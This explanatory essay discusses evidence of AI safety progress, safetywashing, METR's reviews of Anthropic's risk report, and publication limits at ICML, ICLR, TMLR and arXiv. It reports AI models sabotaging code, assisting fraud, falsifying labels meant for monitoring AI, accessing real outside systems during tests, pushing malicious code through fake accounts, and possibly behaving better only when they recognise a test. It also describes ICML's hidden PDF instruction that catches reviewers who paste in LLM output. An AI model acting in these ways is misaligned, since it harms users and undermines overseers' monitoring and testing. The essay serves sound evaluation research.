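For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents because the humans couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

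Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to real use, in which Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best attempt scored 65% in a Petri audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on this same audit, so the comparison overstates how well it did.

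This is about as direct as evidence of safety progress gets, and it covers ten failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the fixes last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also point out that their agents cannot work on a dangerous failure until a test for it exists.

### Safer models, or models that recognize a test?

Anthropic has also reduced failures in its own models. When it trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training environments for harmlessness were plain chats. Anthropic later added tool descriptions to these environments, which substantially reduced harmful behavior by models working as agents, even though the tools weren't useful for the requests.

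New failures keep turning up, however. In July 2026, Anthropic described models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models got into systems belonging to real companies or other outsiders. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the incidents. A wider search, of about 481 million, found no others as serious.

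Newer models may be better behaved, but it is hard to know why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the model, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, pressed a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models did better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause is improved training or awareness of being tested. Improved training would be progress, but if the models are just recognizing tests, a good score is weaker evidence of good behavior than it used to be.

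Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees this as a general problem. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Researchers also have no settled method for testing whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

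### When a more capable model looks safer

An older worry was that safety scores might rise just because models were becoming more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this for common safety benchmarks. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the single number that best summarized the differences between models on 12 ordinary benchmarks. It captured about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

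| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
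| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise the result as safety progress. They called this "safetywashing" and added that researchers may have an incentive to present capability work as safety work because grantmakers fund safety work. Their result also supports the commenter's objection to a "truthful" benchmark in a fellowship paper.

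A property that correlates highly with capability will probably improve anyway as models get stronger, so a safety donor gains little by paying for it, even if the property is important. Negative correlations indicate problems that capability was making worse. In 2024, for example, more capable models were more sycophantic.

The models in that study are now very old, and the correlations may have changed. Later work has dealt with part of the problem. Chen and colleagues compared each model with itself before and after a short retraining, without a stronger model to imitate, so general progress in AI can't explain why sycophancy fell. Ren and colleagues had doubted that holding the model constant would be enough, because researchers tend to drop the practice once a benchmark becomes popular. Two years on, Cotra worries that developers may train models to do well on the benchmarks themselves,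 which a low correlation with capability wouldn't rule out.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its own models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most cases. But it rates safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to succeed against a model that is secretly misaligned across the board.

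The testing organization METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

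The most serious evidence against a comfortable view of the field's progress is that reviewers were still reassured mostly by what the models couldn't do, even after the number of safety papers accepted at large conferences had grown 38-fold between 2020 and 2025. That reassurance weakens with every more capable model. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

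The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues assessed only one company, Anthropic, and worked only from its internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They judged that the safeguards provided less of the reassurance than the models' limits did, which doesn't imply that the safeguards are useless.

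Repeated reviews of this kind could measure progress. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of misalignment risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If METR asked the same questions every year, funders could see whether its conclusions came to depend more on safeguards and less on the models' weaknesses.

### Why judging quality is so hard

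Experts often disagree about which research is best, which is a problem for a funder who distrusts paper counts and could ask experts instead. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to rate 135 research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, drawing on questions behind real projects in the Anthropic Fellows Program.

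Four researchers rated each group of three proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often researchers from different pairs, who had not heard each other's discussions, agreed on which of two proposals was better. The researchers agreed 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, when guessing would give 50%, so discussion didn't help overall. It did help when a researcher reported strong confidence, raising agreement from 59% to 68%, but only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion met that standard.

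To build a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and several other leading models did no better than guessing. The order of the proposals easily swayed the models' choices, and when both proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it.

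A paper count may have little to do with safety, but it is tempting when grantmakers disagree about the quality of research. Two grantmakers who count the papers on the same list will get the same number, even if they would back different teams after judging the work. The number is also easier to defend to a board or a disappointed applicant.

Researchers may disagree less about finished work than about these proposals, which were all written by the same model. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong also doubted that the participants had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers' favorites might not have produced the best results. A funder could still borrow from the method by asking reviewers how confident they are and trusting them most when the difference is large.

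The contrast with Chen and colleagues' agents is worrying. AI can now find good fixes quickly when a test gives a clear score, but it is poor at choosing between research ideas when there is no such test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that automated research could look compelling while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. More papers of that kind would be worse than none, because developers might be confident that they had aligned a model when they had failed.

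### Did the papers cause the progress?

As AI safety produced more papers, researchers learned to fix some failures and developers adopted some of their methods. The volume may have contributed to this progress, since more studies give a field more chances to find something useful, and MATS's rising citations suggest that its growth brought in more than filler. But money and talent would increase both papers and progress, even if half of the papers had no effect. Developers also have their own reasons to fix models that cheat or deceive customers.

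In a small experiment by Chen and colleagues, five agents normally read one another's results as they worked. Without the shared forum, the share of the gap that the agents closed on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. In a separate comparison, removing the initial review of published research reduced it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was run only once, so chance could explain some of the difference. If the effect is real, it is a good reason to publish results. It is little evidence about the value of publishing the same result three times, and human readers tire sooner than these agents do.

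The evidence lacks a comparison of teams that do similar research but publish different numbers of papers. A funder could make one by randomly assigning fellowship teams to one of two reporting rules. Half the teams would list every paper, and the rest would submit one full account of each project. Two or three years later, judges who didn't know which rule a team had followed would check whether other people had replicated its results and whether a developer had adopted its methods.

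Such a trial would have to be large because adoption is rare. If 5% of teams produced an adopted method under one rule and 10% under the other, the funder would need about 435 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than any fellowship has.

Working backwards would take fewer resources. Developers could list the safety methods in their released models, and researchers could trace each one to the project that introduced it. They could then compare the team behind that project with others that worked on the same problem at the same time, counting each team's projects as well as its papers. This would show whether useful methods tend to come from teams that complete many studies or from teams that write many papers about a few, though it wouldn't prove what caused the successes.

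## Limits set by conferences, journals and arXiv, and what they show so far

Conferences, journals and preprint servers can change the rules for everyone who submits to them, whereas a funder would struggle to run a trial on hundreds of fellowship teams. Several venues have changed their rules since late 2025 because they had run short of reviewers and moderators. The changes also test a few ideas about low-value papers, such as whether people submit fewer of them when each submission counts against an allowance. However, no venue kept a comparison group, and most results aren't in yet.

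### ICML's rule on thin slices

ICML's 2026 conference took the most direct action against splitting findings across papers. Agarwal and colleagues, who chaired its program, wanted to deter "thinly sliced contributions", or large numbers of papers that differ only slightly. They tightened an existing rule so that an author's other submissions to ICML now count as earlier work. If two submissions share an author and a topic, each must cite the other and discuss it in the text. Authors must also attach anonymous copies so that reviewers can compare the papers.

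Authors have to decide which of their papers are related. ICML suggests imagining a reader who skims two of the papers side by side. If that reader would wonder how they differ, or how much one adds to the other, the papers should cite each other. Anyone checking whether findings were split across papers would ask the same question, and the authors are most likely to know the answer.

Suppose the three fellows with the lie-detecting probes had sent ICML three papers. A reviewer of the paper on model A would learn from it that the probes fail on lies about the model's own actions, and could ask why that result was in a different paper. This deals with the worst effect of splitting, that readers of one slice miss the finding that limits it. Agarwal and colleagues also treat submitting thin slices as an abuse in itself, for which authors can lose all their papers. But they don't say how many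 similar papers are too many, so three that openly cite one another might still get through. The fellows could then list all three.

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject a paper that fails to cite a related submission, along with every other paper its authors have submitted. This applies even if the paper differs substantively from the ones it should have cited, so a careless author with two good papers could have both rejected. ICML also collects the names of people who break its ethics rules and may share them with organizations that request them for making decisions, which could presumably include safety funders.

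The rule covers only papers submitted to ICML. The fellows could send one slice there and another to a different conference, and ICML's reviewers would have no way to know about the second unless it was public. This gap probably matters a lot, since most of the papers AAAI rejected for overlap had their counterpart at another venue.

ICML doesn't seem to have published how many papers it rejected for thin slicing. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, but these were rejected because reviewers had used language models after agreeing not to. The organizers hid an instruction in each PDF telling any language model that read it to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. A reviewer who pasted in a chatbot's answer would probably submit both phrases. The organizers found 795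 such reviews by 506 people and checked every one by hand. ICML then rejected the papers of the 398 people who were reviewing in return for having their own work reviewed.

These rejections were unrelated to splitting, but they make ICML's threats more credible because it was willing to reject hundreds of papers for reasons other than their content.

### ICLR's limits on authors

In November 2025, ICLR also reported possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of one paper without citing the others, and promised "severe consequences". Its later account of the 2026 conference reported 779 desk rejections (rejections without full review) but gave no separate figure for near-copies.

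For 2027, ICLR limited how many papers each person could submit, which is much easier to enforce than a rule about overlap. Nobody could be an author on more than 20 papers, or on more than one paper that had no qualified reviewer among its authors. A qualified reviewer has at least one accepted paper at a listed venue, such as ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML or TMLR. ICLR warned authors who were over a limit when they registered their abstracts. If they were still over it at the final deadline, ICLR would reject papers at random until everyone was within the limits.

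ICLR explains that peer review needs experts, and a fast-growing field may have too few to review all the newcomers' papers. Much of the growth came before AI tools could do serious research, but people can now generate something that looks like a paper without being able to check its claims. Established researchers also feel pressure to use these tools to publish more. ICLR adds that AI systems seem to have poor taste in research questions, and refers readers to a post on "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability" by the chairs of COLM, a conference on language models. "Slopterpretability" presumably refers to interpretability, one of the largest areas of AI safety.

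About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these, and accepted those that went to full review at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee. These figures must be rough, because they imply that ICLR desk-rejected 5% of all submissions, which is more than it reported for the whole conference. The low acceptance rate suggests that many of the papers were weak, though ICLR also found excellent ones among them. Beginners would be expected to write weaker papers whether or not they split their findings.

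The limit would have affected only a small part of the 2026 conference. About 40% of the papers without a qualified reviewer, or about 8% of all submissions, had authors who submitted more than one such paper. The limit would have removed fewer than that, because each author could keep one. If each of these authors had submitted two, it would have removed about 4% of all submissions. ICLR expected the numbers to be much higher in 2027.

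The limit of 20 affects even fewer people. Under 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026, and none had more than 20 papers accepted. ICLR's organizers doubt that anyone can contribute meaningfully to that many papers, and think a much lower limit would have been defensible. They chose a high one because junior researchers in large groups can't always control which papers their supervisor joins.

ICLR 2027's new one-paper limit would stop three fellows who had never published from splitting their findings into three joint papers. They could still submit three papers by listing one fellow as the sole author of each, but each fellow would then be credited on one paper instead of three. Or they could add a mentor who had published at a listed venue, which would lift the limit. A mentor on three papers would have to review at least six papers in return, while the three papers would need about nine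 reviews.

Decisions for ICLR 2027 are due on December 9, 2026, so it is too early to judge the limits by what the conference accepts. The conference clearly grew despite them. By early November, reviewers had already reviewed about twice as many papers as the year before, though the number might have been even higher without the limits.

ICLR plans to share data on the results, and because its reviews are public, other people can analyze the results too. If it rejected many papers at random for exceeding a limit, someone could follow them for a year and compare them with similar papers that stayed in. If nearly all the rejected papers turned up at other conferences and workshops, the limit would have moved the work elsewhere without reducing it.

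### Publishing the names on rejected papers

ICLR also publishes the authors' names for every paper it receives, including rejected ones. Reviewers don't see the names, which ICLR releases after the decisions. If authors withdraw a paper after the submission deadline, ICLR publishes their names immediately. The policy is old, but ICLR now considers it especially valuable because it thinks people who ask others to spend time on their paper should be willing to have their names on it in public. TMLR lets authors choose whether to reveal their names if their paper is rejected.

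The organizers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop have suggested that other venues follow ICLR in making the names on rejected papers public. They had some reason to think authors would care, since nearly everyone they asked about the most heavily AI-written abstracts refused to let them be printed as examples. One researcher replied that reputation no longer means anything to 95% of the people behind the current flood of papers. That number is a guess, but ICLR's submissions doubled in a year even though authors knew their names would be published. Rejection is also not very embarrassing at a conference that rejects most papers.

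Publishing the names may do more to reveal splitting than to deter it, because anyone can look up all the papers a person submitted to ICLR and compare them. If someone split a study into three papers and sent them to a conference that publishes only what it accepts, and only one got in, outsiders would see just that one.

### TMLR's annual budget

The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) could suit researchers with thin papers. Its editors ask whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, and they accept papers "even if the contribution or significance of the work is modest". They don't allow authors to reuse text, figures or results from a paper at another peer-reviewed venue with permanent proceedings. That rules out the crudest splitting, but researchers who carefully divide a study into papers with separate results could still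 get them accepted.

TMLR now also gives each author an annual submission allowance. According to TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, every submission, even one the journal desk-rejects, uses part of each author's allowance, and it uses less when the paper has more authors. An author who always writes alone can submit two papers a year, while one whose papers all have nine authors can submit nine. The journal's reviewers and editors get twice the allowance.

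The formula comes from Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, whose author was also ICML's scientific integrity chair in 2026. With TMLR's settings, everyone starts the year with a budget of 2, and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

1 ÷ (1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/*a*ᵖ)

where *p* is about 0.54, the value at which exactly nine papers with nine authors fit into the budget.

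| Authors on each paper | Cost to each author | Papers a year | Papers a year for TMLR's reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 5 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 | 18 |

A researcher can submit papers with different numbers of authors in the same year. A paper written alone uses half of the year's budget, and a paper with nine authors uses one ninth. Someone who submits one solo paper and four nine-author papers has used 1/2 + 4/9, or 17/18, of the budget, so a fifth nine-author paper would exceed it.

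If the three fellows split their study into three papers, they would use about two-thirds of their budgets and have room for one more joint paper that year. If they wrote it up as one paper, they could submit three others. Splitting therefore means giving up other papers, but only for people who would otherwise have used their whole budget. A fellow with only one study to publish could use the rest of the budget to split it without giving up anything.

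Shah designed the formula to treat collaborations fairly without encouraging people to add names. Under a fixed limit, a paper with nine authors counts as much against each author's limit as a paper written alone. If each paper's count were instead split equally among its authors, people could submit far more papers just by adding co-authors. Shah borrows a model of academic credit in which the first author of a nine-author paper gets about 35% of the credit. Shah then sets *p* to 1, so that a paper's count against the limit falls at the same rate as the first author's credit when co-authors are added, and a first author gains nothing by adding them.

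TMLR chose more generous settings, and Shah warns that adding names can benefit authors when *p* is below 1. Two papers written alone earn an author 2 units of credit, while nine papers as the first of nine authors earn 9 × 0.35, or about 3.2. A count of the author's titles rises from two to nine. Each paper also uses up part of the eight co-authors' own budgets, which will discourage some of them, but those who don't otherwise submit to TMLR have no other use for theirs. TMLR requires every author to have made a substantial intellectual contribution, though editors can't easily check this.

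The limit is strictest for single authors, whose papers at TMLR had increased 13-fold in a year. TMLR doesn't seem to have published any results from the limit yet. If the number of single-author papers falls, someone should check whether the total fell too, because authors may just have added a second name.

### arXiv's three changes

arXiv worries mostly about papers that people haven't written or checked themselves. Paul Ginsparg, who founded it, told Singh (2025) that its rejection rate had climbed since 2023 and that most of the surge came from new submitters, not from its regular authors. Ginsparg's son had asked a chatbot how to publicize a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes it produced an abstract, a typeset paper with references, and instructions for submitting to arXiv, along with the advice to register with an institutional email address.

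The first change came on October 31, 2025, when arXiv began requiring peer review before submission for computer science surveys and position papers, as announced in *Attention Authors* (2025). Surveys were a sensible place to start, since Ginsparg had mentioned content-free surveys as a way to pad a résumé. But most split findings would be in ordinary research papers, which the rule does not cover.

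Since January 21, 2026, an institutional email address alone has not been enough for a first submission to arXiv. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that first-time authors now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, unless they have already posted in the same section. The chair of arXiv's editorial council said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. Fellows can usually ask a mentor for an endorsement, but someone working alone may have to persuade a stranger.

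In May 2026, arXiv announced penalties for authors who fail to check what a language model has written. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, said that "incontrovertible evidence" of this would lead to a one-year ban, 404 Media reported. Such evidence includes invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make further changes. After the ban, authors would have to get their papers accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this condition depends on the reason for the ban and typically ends after three such papers.

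arXiv still lets people use AI to write papers if they check the results. NeurIPS was stricter with its 2026 position papers. Authors and reviewers who broke a commitment not to use AI risked having all their submissions to that track rejected.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubted that arXiv could enforce its ban. A recent study had estimated that authors would post thousands of papers with invented references on arXiv every year, and Richardson pointed out in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursued only a few cases, the risk of punishment might be too small to deter anyone. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner, welcomed the ban because science has many rules but few ways of enforcing them. Another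 difficulty, according to Sigurðsson, is that detection tools soon stop working as AI improves and authors adapt.

The number of bans doesn't seem to be public. arXiv received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025, and more than 30,000 in March 2026, after the first two changes. These totals can't show whether the changes worked, since they cover every subject and include papers that arXiv later rejects. None of the three changes would stop an established author from posting one experiment as three preprints with real references.

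### Who pays for the limits

ICLR acknowledges that its one-paper limit is hard on some good researchers. A newcomer may have several strong papers waiting because careless reviewers rejected them the first time. An experienced security researcher who moves into AI safety may also count as new, because ICLR's list contains only venues for AI, language, vision and robotics. ICLR replies that without limits everyone, including newcomers, gets worse reviews. The limit probably helps most fellows more than it hurts them. Few people finish two separate studies in twelve weeks, so it rarely restricts them unless they want to split one study into several papers.

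Gift authorship is a more serious problem, because the limit makes a published researcher's name valuable to people who haven't published. ICLR says it is watching for such arrangements and asks people to report them. It also stops authors from adding names after the abstract deadline, five days before the full papers are due. But lending a name requires little extra reviewing. A researcher on three or more papers must review at least six, however many they join, so someone on 20 papers could write only six reviews while those papers would need about 60. The limit of 20 does stop anyone from doing this for hundreds of newcomers, and it would restrict a program director named on most of a program's papers, as at Algoverse.

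Limits can also punish people who kept to them. If a professor is on 25 papers, each with a different student who has submitted nothing else, a conference with a limit of 20 has to reject five. The professor still has 20 papers, but five students lose their only one. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* that with more than three authors, a conference may be unable to enforce a limit without hurting someone who kept to it. They proposed choosing which papers to reject so that the harm is spread more fairly.

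A conference can also avoid some of the rejections by choosing carefully which papers to reject. If two professors are each one paper over the limit and have written a paper together, rejecting that paper brings both within the limit, while a careless choice would mean rejecting two. Several conferences in 2025 simply rejected excess papers in order of their ID numbers. *Accept More, Reject Less* (Li, Song and Zhang, 2025) used 11 years of ICLR data and found that a better method could avoid up to 19% of unnecessary rejections. ICLR chooses at random, without trying to reduce the number of rejections, but its early warning lets authors look for ways to do so.

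Penalties that spread to co-authors are harsher, because nobody gets a warning. At ICML, a group leader can lose every paper because one student split findings across several thin papers without the leader's knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues want group leaders to check what goes out under their names, which is reasonable for someone who runs a laboratory. Punishing an innocent fellow who has little say over what teammates submit is harder to defend. arXiv also typically holds all co-authors responsible, so one teammate's invented references could bar a fellow from posting there for a year, just when they are looking for their next job.

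### What the limits leave alone

The three fellows could list five entries from one study: a forum post, three preprints and a workshop paper. The limits at ICML, ICLR and TMLR don't apply to any of them. arXiv might ask for an endorsement, which the mentor could provide. A funder who counted all five as outputs before the new rules would still do so.

Authors who reach a limit can easily take their work elsewhere. ICML and ICLR both let authors post a submission as a preprint, and ICLR accepts papers that have already appeared at a workshop without permanent proceedings. Workshops set their own rules, and one had grown to 801 submissions before ICLR's new limits took effect. One reader of its organizers' analysis suggested separate venues for AI-assisted safety research. Such venues would reduce the load on other reviewers, but they would also give fellows another place to publish part of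 a split finding.

Richardson observed that in computer science, having a complete paper on arXiv can itself bring status. As long as funders and employers agree, a fellow who splits one project into several papers loses little when a conference refuses to take one of them. The limits could even make paper counts less informative. If newcomers have less room at main conferences, more of their work will come out in forms that few people have reviewed, and a count that weights every paper equally won't show the difference.

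ICLR's limit would matter more to a fellowship whose funder counted only main-conference papers. Three unpublished fellows without a published co-author would then have one joint paper to submit, and a good reason to put the whole study in it. But that funder would also give no credit for a useful tool, or for an important result the fellows had posted early so that others could act on it.
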